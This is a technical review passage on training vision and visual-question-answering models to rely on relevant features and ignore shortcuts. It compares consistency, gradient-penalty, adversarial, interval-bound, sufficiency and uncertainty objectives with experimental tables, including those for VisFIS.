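An average KL divergence of 0.02 over many images is a much weaker guarantee than a divergence of 0.02 on each image. The predictions could stay identical for 99 images while the probability of the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.10 on the hundredth. The average also covers only the changes sampled during training. Khazem (2026) gives this warning in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, which applies a consistency loss to images with mild noise or blur.

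Khazem adds a penalty that increases the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. If the correct class leads by γ, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most *L* per unit of change in the image, the predicted class stays the same under any change smaller than γ/*L*. With the two losses together, a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 63.4% to 69.2% on ordinary images and from 20.0% to 24.6% on damaged ones. The noise and blur covered the whole image, so this experiment doesn't test invariance to backgrounds.

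Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, found that the consistency loss helped only alongside other losses. They trained CLIP's image network to tell live faces from printed photographs and replayed videos. They blanked a random 30% of the image patches, and the consistency loss trained the model's prediction on the blanked image to match its prediction on the full image, which they treated as a constant. Two other losses trained the model to classify the blanked image correctly and to predict the internal features of the missing patches.

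They tested the model on four datasets, each time training on the other three. The average error was 3.74% with all the losses, 4.97% without the consistency loss, and 5.33% with only the consistency loss added. Continuing ordinary training alone gave 3.97%. Most of the increase from dropping the consistency loss came from one dataset, where the error rose from 2.50% to 6.67%. Random patches can hide the evidence of an attack, and the consistency loss then trains the model to stay confident without that evidence, which is the opposite of the uncertainty objective.

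### Penalizing the gradient on irrelevant features

Ross and colleagues proposed a method in 2017 that needs no altered images. It penalizes the gradient of the model's output *f* with respect to the irrelevant features of each training example:

$$R = \sum_n \left\lVert \bigl(1-e^{(n)}\bigr)\odot\frac{\partial f(x^{(n)})}{\partial x^{(n)}}\right\rVert^2$$

A gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes. Suppose a number *u* describes the background, with +1 for a lake and −1 for a forest, and a model's score for "water bird" is $3u-u^3$. The slope is $3-3u^2$, which is zero at both +1 and −1, so the gradient penalty is zero on every training image. Yet replacing the lake with a forest changes the score from 2 to −2 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.12.

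Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analyse this weakness for a model with two input numbers, the second of which is a shortcut. They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each input has a length scale, which is roughly how far that input must move before the function changes much. A ratio α/β sets the expected inverse square of both length scales, so a small ratio means very smooth functions. Heo and colleagues force the slope along the shortcut to be zero at every training point, and prove that moving the shortcut by δ still changes the output:

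$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2) \ge \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\bigl(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\bigr)$$

Here Θ means "of the order of". Making α/β small shrinks this lower bound, but the same ratio governs the key feature, so the model also responds less to real evidence. A small neural network behaved similarly on artificial points in a plane. With the gradient penalty, its decision boundary did not depend on the shortcut close to each training point but curved between the points. Only a strong penalty on the network's weights straightened it.

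### Searching for the worst irrelevant change

The alternative that Heo and colleagues recommend is to train on harmful changes to the irrelevant features:

$$L = \ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\bigl(f(x+\epsilon\odot(1-e)),y\bigr)$$

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, κ limits the change to each pixel, and α is now a loss weight. Computing the maximum exactly is usually impossible, so they compare three approximations:

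- Random noise: average the loss over several random changes.
- Adversarial search: repeatedly adjust the irrelevant pixels in the direction that raises the loss, staying within the limit κ. The search can miss the worst change.
- Interval bounds: pass a range of values for each pixel through the network to get a range for each class score, then train on the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for the others.

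Interval bounds cover every allowed change, but they can be far too wide. If two internal values both equal the same background pixel, which lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero. Interval arithmetic uses only the two ranges, so it gives the difference a range of −2 to 2. Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for small networks.

In the two-input setting, their second theorem limits the change in output from above:

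$$\bigl|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\bigr| \le 2G\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

where α/β is again the smoothness ratio, and $\delta_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the largest shortcut change and output. *G* is the largest distance, along the shortcut, from any possible input to one where training achieved a low loss. If training succeeds for every value of the shortcut, *G* is zero and the model needs no extra smoothing. The theorem doesn't say how to achieve that, and it becomes harder as the number of irrelevant features grows.

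Another of their results shows how random noise fails in this case. Suppose *D* irrelevant features all equal the label in training, while one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/*K*. A linear model trained with random noise gives the relevant feature a weight of *K*/(*K* + *D*). For *K* = 10, the weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and about 0.01 with 1,000. Independent noise averages out over many pixels, so the mean of the pixels still reveals the label. Changing all the pixels together, for example by replacing a lake with a forest, would avoid this problem.

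### Gradient penalties against perturbations

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets with known shortcuts:

- Digits: each image contains a handwritten digit next to a patch whose colour reveals the label in training. The two halves swap places at random, and in testing the patch indicates a wrong label.
- Leaves: the task is to recognize diseased leaves, and the masks mark the background. The test images have a constant colour in place of the background.
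- Skin: the task is to recognize skin cancer. About half of the harmless images contain a coloured patch, which the masks mark.

The table gives average and worst-group accuracy. The groups are the classes, except in the skin data, where they also depend on whether the patch is present. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds paper, uses group labels instead of masks. CDEP penalizes the irrelevant region's estimated contribution to the prediction.

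| Training | Digits, average | Digits, worst | Leaves, average | Leaves, worst | Skin, average | Skin, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 | 71.3 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.1 | 28.1 | 74.2 | 58.0 | 66.6 | 58.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 72.4 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 | 67.9 | 54.2 | 73.4 | 60.9 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 76.3 | 64.5 | 77.1 | 55.2 |
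| Adversarial search | 67.6 | 51.4 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 76.6 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |

On leaves and skin, adversarial search and interval bounds beat the gradient penalty on the worst group by 4 to 10 points. On digits, no single method did well, but combining two of them nearly solved the task. Gradient measurements may explain this, since the gradient penalty made the model insensitive to the patch but also weakened its response to the digit, while with interval bounds the model responded mainly to the digit but was still somewhat influenced by the patch. The digit results depend on tuning with images in which the patch was misleading, and a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut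 wouldn't have such images.

On the skin images, the methods also made the model considerably worse at detecting cancer. Accuracy on cancerous images fell from 79.6% to 63.2% with the gradient penalty, 71.7% with adversarial search and 70.4% with both. Accuracy on harmless images without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, 65.4% and 69.6%, respectively. In the training data a missing patch was evidence of cancer, so a model that stops using the patch loses information that helped it detect cancer.

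Heo and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-18 and, on six ImageNet classes, measured how much more the model responded to noise in the key region than in the irrelevant one, on a scale where higher is better. Ordinary training scored 47.9, with an average accuracy of 96.4%. The gradient penalty scored 52.5 with 88.3% accuracy, adversarial search 58.7 with 93.8%, and the two combined 65.0 with 94.6%. Adversarial search therefore beat the gradient penalty on both measures, but ordinary training remained the most accurate on average.

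### Separating features inside the network

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains for invariance without importance masks. It divides the network's internal features into a salient part $z_s$, which the classifier uses, and a remainder, which it doesn't. For the salient part, it selects features that vary little within a class compared with their overall variation. Two further loss terms use HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero for independent variables. One reduces the dependence between the image and the salient features, so that these keep only what the task requires, and the other reduces the dependence between the label and the remainder.

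Their theorem limits the average change in the class scores *h* when every image changes by at most *r*:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x+\delta(x))-h(x)\rVert_2 \le A\,r\sqrt{Cs}\;\mathrm{HSIC}(x,z_s)+o(r)$$

Here *s* is the number of salient features, *A* combines constants such as the size of the network's weights, and *o*(*r*) is negligible for small changes. Cutting *s* from 100 to 25 halves the main term if everything else stays the same. The proof assumes inputs from a truncated normal distribution, which photographs don't follow. The bound covers changes to the bird as well as the lake, so a low value doesn't show that the model ignores the right features.

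The experiments test this more directly. In one, an attacker could change each background pixel in photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras by at most 3 of its 255 brightness levels. The table compares H-SPLID with ordinary training and with the best of six other methods that penalize large weights, unnecessary features or dependence on the input.

| Test | Ordinary | Best other method | H-SPLID |
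|---|---|---|---|
| Four animals, no attack | 98.1 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Four animals, background attack | 34.4 | 43.0 | 57.5 |
| Four animals, stronger background attack | 26.4 | 38.8 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet-9, backgrounds from random classes | 51.2 | 56.4 | 59.5 |
| Wild animals in unusual surroundings | 58.4 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| Skin images, surroundings partly covered | 62.9 | 66.2 | 69.5 |

The gains on natural changes of background were smaller than those against attacks. The division into two parts and the HSIC terms each improved accuracy. In a separate comparison under the weaker background attack, accuracy was 33.8% with cross-entropy alone, 43.7% with the division, 42.7% with the HSIC terms and 57.1% with the full method.

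Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate a feature from a context that always accompanies it. Separating the two still requires outside information, such as an importance mask.

### Collapse to a constant

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly invariant. Ameta, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *DRIFT*, which detects AI-generated images but trains only on real ones. Because the training data has no second class, a network could bring the invariance loss to zero by giving every image the same internal features.

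The method has three safeguards. The network must be able to reconstruct the image from its features. It matches its features to those of a teacher, a slowly updated average of its own past versions, so that a sudden collapse can't immediately change the targets. A second set of features must respond more strongly to severe changes, such as heavy compression, than the first set does to mild ones.

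In classification, the task loss normally prevents collapse, but this depends on how the losses are weighted. In the two-class bird example with a 95% match, always answering 0.5 has a lower total loss than using only the background once the invariance weight is above about 0.19. A classifier that uses the bird is better than either, but training may not find it if the bird is much harder to learn than the background. Heo and colleagues' loss is safer because it compares the altered image with the true label.

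Invariant risk minimization also combines invariance with accuracy. It trains on data from several environments, such as photographs from different regions, and looks for features that allow low prediction error and for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Lopez-Paz, who helped develop the method, writes that there was limited evidence that it worked better than ordinary training.

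### Wrong masks and guessed changes

If the mask fails to mark an irrelevant feature, the model can keep using that feature as a shortcut. The skin masks marked only the coloured patch and missed other misleading features, but training with these masks still helped.

Marking a key feature as irrelevant does more damage, because training then teaches the classifier to ignore real evidence. Suppose bill shape separates two species perfectly, while colour matches the species 80% of the time. If the mask marks the bill as irrelevant, a fully invariant classifier can use only colour, so its accuracy is at most 80% instead of 100%.

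Even with a correct mask, the altered examples may not cover enough possibilities. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, study counterfactual examples, which show how an input would have looked if one fact had been different. Their task is to predict whether a product review is helpful, whatever the reviewer thinks of the product. In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic:

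| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

An editor given a positive review will probably assume that the reviewer was straightforward and liked the product, and write a negative version. This guess is right 90% of the time if likes and dislikes are equally common. But a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product could also have written the positive review, and would have written a neutral one if they had liked it. The editor never writes that neutral version, so training makes the model treat positive and negative reviews alike but doesn't constrain how it treats neutral ones.

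Mouli and colleagues prove that editing based on the most likely guess about the circumstances never imposes more invariance than considering every possibility, and can impose less. They propose covering all the likely circumstances, for instance by sampling them and giving them to the human editors. Similarly, an inpainting model that always replaces a lake with the most likely alternative, such as a forest, wouldn't teach a bird classifier to ignore beaches.

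### Excessive invariance

Ordinary adversarial examples change a model's answer without changing the true label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) study invariance-based adversarial examples, which change the true label while the model's answer stays the same.

To find such examples, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which can reconstruct an image exactly from its internal features. A few of these features, $z_s$, serve as the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining features from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the same scores as the first. On ImageNet, they could change what a picture showed without changing any of the 1,000 class probabilities. The network was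 about as accurate as VGG19, a standard design, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

They explain this by dividing the information that the image carries about the label:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)$$

Cross-entropy increases only the first term on the right. Once the scores predict the training labels, using other evidence doesn't lower the loss, so the unused evidence can remain in $z_n$. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the features their digit network ignored, and it predicted the label better than the network's scores did.

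Their remedy sets this second classifier, with prediction *q*, against the main network:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; -\log p_y(z_s)+\log q_y(z_n)$$

Training adjusts the second classifier's weights φ to predict the label from the ignored features, and the main network's weights θ to make that impossible. Like the uncertainty objective, this makes predictions from the leftover features uninformative. The uncertainty objective uses a mask to fix the leftover part of the input in advance, whereas here training can move evidence from the ignored features into the scores.

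Jacobsen and colleagues tested the method on digits with an added shortcut. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left edge revealed the class during training, and the test images lacked this pixel. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images. The invertible network misclassified 57.1% when trained with cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new loss. In another version, each digit class had its own background texture during training, and the test images had random textures. The error rates were 87.8% for the ResNet, 73.7% for the invertible network with cross-entropy and 60.0% with the new loss. The new loss made the networks use more of the digit, but many errors remained.

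*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that training for invariance can cause the same fault. Defences against adversarial examples usually make a model ignore any change below a certain size, but a small change can alter the true label. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

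They generated such images automatically by finding the closest digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and copying parts of it into the original. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a sample of normal and altered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With about 25 changed pixels, 55% of the automatic attacks succeeded. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic attacks and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

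The next table shows how often several models agreed with people's new labels on the images where the label had changed.

| Model | Few pixels changed | Each pixel by up to 0.3 | Each pixel by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against changes to each pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against the total size of the change | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

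All five defended models tested did worse than the undefended one in every column. Agreement with people kept falling as models were trained against progressively larger changes.

Another model was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically generated examples, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed the original label was still right even after the digit had changed.

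Ordinary test accuracy doesn't expose this fault because the test digits are tidy and centred. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and remains one after large changes to individual pixels. A model can use such a feature and score well while ignoring the shape that defines the digit.

Importance masks avoid part of the problem because they limit where a change may occur instead of how large it may be. Replacing the whole lake behind a gull is a huge change in pixels, but it doesn't turn the gull into a sparrow. Tramèr and colleagues found some support for this approach. Models agreed with people more often when training included small rotations and shifts, which don't affect a digit's identity. However, models that were also trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model.

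### How an uncertainty term helps

An uncertainty term makes it harder for a classifier to ignore the key features altogether. Suppose a two-class model assigns 0.95 to "water bird" on a full photograph, and KL(*U*, *p*) is at most 0.02 once the bird is masked. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability on the masked image is between 0.4 and 0.6. Masking the bird therefore lowers the probability by at least 0.35, so the model can't be invariant to that region.

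The protection is only partial, because masking a feature differs from replacing it with another. A model that uses the lake only when a bird is present satisfies the uncertainty loss, but would still classify a sparrow over water as a water bird. In the digit example, a model could be uncertain about a blank image but predict the same digit after a 3 becomes a 5.

The invariance term helps with the sparrow, because replacing the lake would change the model's answer. It can't help when the digit itself changes, because it compares only images with the same key features. Correcting that fault requires training examples in which the key features and the label change together. Tramèr and colleagues mention such work on text, in which people make the smallest edits that change a document's meaning.

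## Combining the objectives: the visual question answering experiments

Researchers have tested these objectives together mainly on visual question answering (VQA), where the most common shortcut is the question's wording. If most yes-or-no questions in the training data are answered "no", a model can score well on them by answering "no" without using the image. Several groups tried to prevent this by training models to rely on image regions people marked as important, and accuracy rose. However, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found that training models to rely on random regions raised accuracy just as much.

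### Random regions in place of human ones

Shrestha and colleagues tested two methods, HINT and SCR. Both measure how sensitive the probability of an answer *a* is to an image region $v_i$, by adding up the gradient over the numbers that describe the region:

$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_d \frac{\partial p_a}{\partial v_{i,d}}$$

HINT and SCR are both alignment objectives. HINT penalizes a model when the order of regions by the correct answer's sensitivity to them differs from their order of importance to people. SCR penalizes it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong one even more.

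Shrestha and colleagues started with UpDn, a standard model that applies attention to a list of detected objects. They fine-tuned it on the questions that had human annotations, then repeated the training with three kinds of wrong importance scores. They tested mainly on VQA-CPv2, where the answer frequencies for each type of question differ between the training and test sets, unlike in VQAv2. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

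| Importance scores | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Human, inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2, the versions of each method didn't differ significantly from one another. Any two versions of the same method were both right or both wrong on at least 89% of the questions.

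Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training made the models forget the answer frequencies in the training set. Accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. "No" is more common than "yes" in that set but less common in the test set, so anything that weakens the preference for "no" raises the test score. With human scores, HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and SCR raised it to 70.3%. On questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 47.5% with HINT and 48.0% with SCR.

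To check this explanation, they trained UpDn with a loss that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, toward zero. The loss needed no annotations, and applying it to 1% of the training examples raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%. It resembles an uncertainty objective applied to complete images, so a model can't learn from it which regions matter.

The human scores did have some effect. With SCR, accuracy on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number was 48.0% with human scores and 45.1% with random ones. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three most relevant.

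Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that really uses the right regions should do well on both the training and test distributions. Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS with these findings in mind and tested it with random masks as well as human ones.

### The five-term loss

VisFIS adds four terms to the task loss:

$$L = -\lambda_1\log p_y(x) - \lambda_2\log p_y(x_e) + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U,p(x_u)\bigr) - \lambda_4\cos(e,\tilde e) + \lambda_5\lVert\tilde e_u\rVert_1$$

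Here $\tilde e$ holds the model's own importance score for each object, and $\tilde e_u$ is the part for irrelevant objects. From left to right, the terms are the task loss and the sufficiency, uncertainty, alignment and invariance objectives. The importance scores come from the gradient of an answer's score, which worked slightly better in VisFIS than two more elaborate methods.

The invariance term therefore penalizes importance scores rather than comparing predictions. Ying and colleagues also tried a consistency loss, $\mathrm{KL}(p(x_e), p(x_{e\cup u}))$, where $x_{e\cup u}$ contains the key objects and a random subset of the irrelevant ones. They left it out of the final method because the importance penalty gave higher accuracy.

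The models receive one vector for each detected object, so removing an object means replacing its vector. Ying and colleagues compared five ways of replacing it by accuracy on development data, once with the alignment objective alone and once with the sufficiency objective added.

| Filler | Alignment | Alignment and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 68.41 | 68.55 |
| All −1 | 68.29 | 70.67 |
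| Added random noise | 68.80 | 69.94 |
| Another object's vector | 67.54 | 69.25 |
| Numbers shuffled among the removed objects | 43.10 | 46.10 |

They chose −1, which had the highest average. A vector of identical numbers is as easy to recognize as a grey patch in a photograph, and this mattered when they used the uncertainty objective alone.

### Data and models

The experiments used three datasets:

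- CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes and exact outlines of the objects that matter to each question. It had 83,000 training questions.
- GQA has photographs and questions generated from detailed annotations, which also identify the relevant objects. Ying and colleagues used 101,000 training questions.
- VQA-HAT has photographs, questions written by people, and importance maps from mouse-tracking. It had 36,000 training questions. The main test left out yes-or-no and number questions.

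An object counted as key if its box overlapped enough with the human annotation.

To create a distribution shift, Ying and colleagues grouped the questions by their first few words. They put 80% of each group on a randomly chosen side of the split and the rest on the other. A type of question common in training could therefore be rare in the out-of-distribution test, or the reverse. They selected models using only in-distribution data.

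They trained UpDn on all three datasets. They tested LXMERT, a pretrained transformer, only on CLEVR-XAI, because its pretraining had included data from the other two.

### Main results

The table shows UpDn's accuracy in distribution (ID) and out of distribution (OOD). In "random masks, correct label", the model learned to give the correct answer with a new random set of objects masked each time. This training needs no human annotations.

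| Training | CLEVR-XAI, ID | CLEVR-XAI, OOD | GQA, ID | GQA, OOD | VQA-HAT, ID | VQA-HAT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.37 | 36.80 | 51.82 | 31.80 | 37.53 | 28.76 |
| Random masks, correct label | 71.72 | 39.08 | 51.59 | 31.65 | 37.99 | 29.34 |
| HINT | 71.32 | 37.96 | 51.38 | 31.99 | 36.93 | 27.38 |
| SCR | 71.48 | 37.31 | 51.54 | 31.61 | 37.24 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 72.82 | 43.78 | 54.81 | 34.88 | 38.75 | 31.21 |
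| VisFIS with random masks | 69.70 | 33.28 | 49.82 | 29.93 | 37.16 | 27.51 |

VisFIS raised accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution test data, and it did worse than ordinary training when given random masks. HINT and SCR had failed both of these checks on VQA-CPv2. They slightly lowered out-of-distribution accuracy on VQA-HAT without the yes-or-no questions that had produced most of their earlier gains.

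The 7-point gain on CLEVR-XAI is probably larger than a typical split would give. When Ying and colleagues randomly split the same questions three more times, VisFIS gained 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points. LXMERT gained only 1.1 points, from 73.76% to 74.83%, and fell to 71.81% with random masks. On GQA, the method helped most when there were between 10,000 and 300,000 training questions.

Their version of Chang and colleagues' method scored 35.38% out of distribution on CLEVR-XAI and 17.98% on VQA-HAT, but it was at a disadvantage because it used shuffling, the filler that had done worst in tuning, and lacked the "not *y*" loss.

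### What each objective contributes

Ying and colleagues then trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI with each objective alone and in several combinations. Besides accuracy, they measured three properties:

- Sufficiency score: accuracy when only the key objects remain.
- Invariance score: how often the answer stays the same when random irrelevant objects join the key ones.
- Confidence without evidence: the average probability of the predicted answer when only irrelevant objects remain. Lower is better.

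| Objectives added to the task loss | OOD accuracy | Sufficiency score | Invariance score | Confidence without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.80 | 48.82 | 77.89 | 55.17 |
| Uncertainty | 38.34 | 10.75 | 86.58 | 4.16 |
| Invariance, as a consistency loss | 35.91 | 72.53 | 93.12 | 76.29 |
| Invariance, as an importance penalty | 38.88 | 45.31 | 76.34 | 71.41 |
| Alignment | 41.61 | 61.19 | 79.51 | 64.22 |
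| Random masks, correct label | 39.08 | 73.59 | 92.59 | 60.93 |
| Sufficiency | 40.91 | 76.94 | 90.82 | 81.42 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.63 | 78.55 | 89.69 | 80.02 |
| Sufficiency and uncertainty | 41.54 | 77.83 | 89.70 | 41.68 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.78 | 76.65 | 91.72 | 43.64 |

The uncertainty objective alone gained 1.54 points, less than random masking with correct labels. It also cut accuracy from 48.82% to 10.75% when only the key objects were shown, although accuracy on complete in-distribution images stayed at 71.30%. The model seems to have become uncertain about any image with objects missing, even when the key objects remained. During training, vectors of −1 appeared only in images whose target was the uniform distribution, so the filler itself reliably predicted that target.

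This also explains the high invariance score. If a model gives almost the same flat distribution for every masked image, its top answer will rarely change when irrelevant objects are added. A model that identifies the key objects and ignores the rest would also score high, so the score can't be used to tell the two apart.

The two forms of the invariance objective had opposite effects. The consistency loss raised the invariance score to 93.12 but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by 0.89 points. The importance penalty raised accuracy by 2.08 points while the invariance score fell slightly, so greater invariance, as measured here, does not explain the gain.

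The sufficiency objective corrects the main fault of the uncertainty objective, which is that a model can satisfy it by becoming uncertain whenever it detects the filler. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a cube, and the answer is "red". The uncertainty objective replaces the cube with −1s and uses a uniform target. The sufficiency objective replaces everything except the cube with −1s and keeps the target "red". Both scenes contain the filler, so a model that relies on detecting it will have a high sufficiency loss. The natural way to satisfy both objectives is to use the cube. A model could still learn to be uncertain when only a few vectors are replaced, because most scenes have more irrelevant objects than key ones.

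The uncertainty objective, in turn, partly corrects a fault of the sufficiency objective. Training only on masked images with confident labels raised confidence without evidence from 55.17% to 81.42%. Adding the uncertainty objective cut this to 41.68% and slightly raised the sufficiency score. Confidence without evidence was still far above the 4.16% reached with the uncertainty objective alone.

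The effect on accuracy was smaller. Adding the uncertainty objective to the sufficiency objective gained 0.63 points out of distribution. Adding both uncertainty and invariance to sufficiency and alignment gained 2.15 points. Ying and colleagues didn't test the full method without the uncertainty objective, so we don't know how much it contributed to that gain. The four objectives' separate gains add up to 12.5 points, but combining them gained 7.0, so their benefits overlap considerably.

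### Which objectives need correct masks

The control with random masks shows that VisFIS as a whole depends on the human annotations. To find out which objectives depend on them, Ying and colleagues used random masks for one objective at a time and kept the human masks for the other three.

| Objective with random masks | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.82 | 43.78 |
| Sufficiency | 69.93 | 36.70 |
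| Alignment | 71.27 | 39.58 |
| Uncertainty | 72.51 | 41.87 |
| Invariance | 72.59 | 44.20 |

Using random masks for only the sufficiency objective eliminated the gain. Accuracy did not fall when random masks were used for the invariance objective. The importance penalty may therefore work as a general limit on the model's gradients, and its benefit isn't evidence that the model learned which objects to ignore.

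The results for the sufficiency objective depend on whether the random masks stay fixed. In this control, each image kept the same random mask throughout training, so the model repeatedly learned to answer a question from the same incomplete set of objects, which did serious harm. Using a new random mask each time, with the correct label, raised accuracy from 36.80% to 39.08%. Human masks raised it to 40.91%, so more than half of the gain from the sufficiency objective needed no human annotations. For the same reason, random masking with correct labels is a fairer baseline for VisFIS than its own fixed-mask control. Out of distribution, VisFIS beat this baseline by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.2 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT.

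### "Right for the right reasons"

A model is "right for the right reasons" when it gets correct answers using the evidence that justifies them. Such a model should also do well on data it hasn't been tested on. Ying and colleagues checked whether their three measures, calculated on in-distribution data, could predict out-of-distribution accuracy. For UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, they fitted a statistical model to the results of 90 trained networks, predicted the accuracy of 10 others, and repeated this 10,000 times with different selections of networks. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy.

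| Measure | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, GQA | UpDn, VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sufficiency score | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Invariance score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Confidence without evidence | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ID accuracy and all three | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

On CLEVR-XAI, the measures of uncertainty and invariance barely predicted how well a model would generalize. Confidence without evidence was a better predictor on both sets of photographs, but the invariance score was better only on GQA. Adding all three measures to in-distribution accuracy improved the prediction only on GQA, and only slightly. Ying and colleagues still consider the properties desirable, but they don't recommend using the scores to measure generalization.

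This weakens the claim that VisFIS improves accuracy by giving models better reasons. VisFIS improved all three scores, but random masking with correct labels produced most of the same improvement in sufficiency and slightly more invariance than VisFIS did. These scores also use the same −1 filler as training, so they partly measure how familiar the model is with the filler. However, the out-of-distribution tests changed the frequency of question types but not the images. A model's response to irrelevant objects might matter more if those objects changed too.

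Individual predictions provide some support for the claim. Ying and colleagues compared the model's importance scores with human ones across 4 million predictions. They also checked whether the model's scores were faithful, meaning that removing or keeping high-scoring objects affected its confidence as expected. When the scores were highly faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if they agreed most with the human scores and about 12.5% of the time if they agreed least. When the scores were unfaithful, agreement made almost no difference to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it suggests that using the right objects helps and that importance scores alone can't show whether a model uses them.

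### A stricter measure of reliance on the image

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, combine the two kinds of masking in a single test for each question. They run the model on all the objects, on only the relevant ones and on only the irrelevant ones. The answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. A model that ignores the image fails because its answer never changes, and a model that becomes unsure of every masked image will usually fail because its answer changes even when the relevant objects remain.

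On GQA, 25.44% of UpDn's answers were well grounded after ordinary training, 26.03% with HINT and 32.58% with VisFIS. A rule-based system reached 36.23%. The measure is biased on yes-or-no questions because it uses only the top answer. A model that assigns "yes" 51% and "no" 49% without the relevant object is properly uncertain, but if its original answer was "yes", that answer counts as badly grounded.

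Reich and colleagues also repeated the GQA experiment with a different object detector. Compared with ordinary training, VisFIS raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 30.83% to 33.42%, a gain close to the original one. It also raised the share of well-grounded answers from 19.33% to 25.18%. VisFIS hardly helped on the remaining questions, where grounding was poor, giving 0.47 correct answers for each wrong one, compared with 0.43 for ordinary training.

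### Missing objects and easy tests

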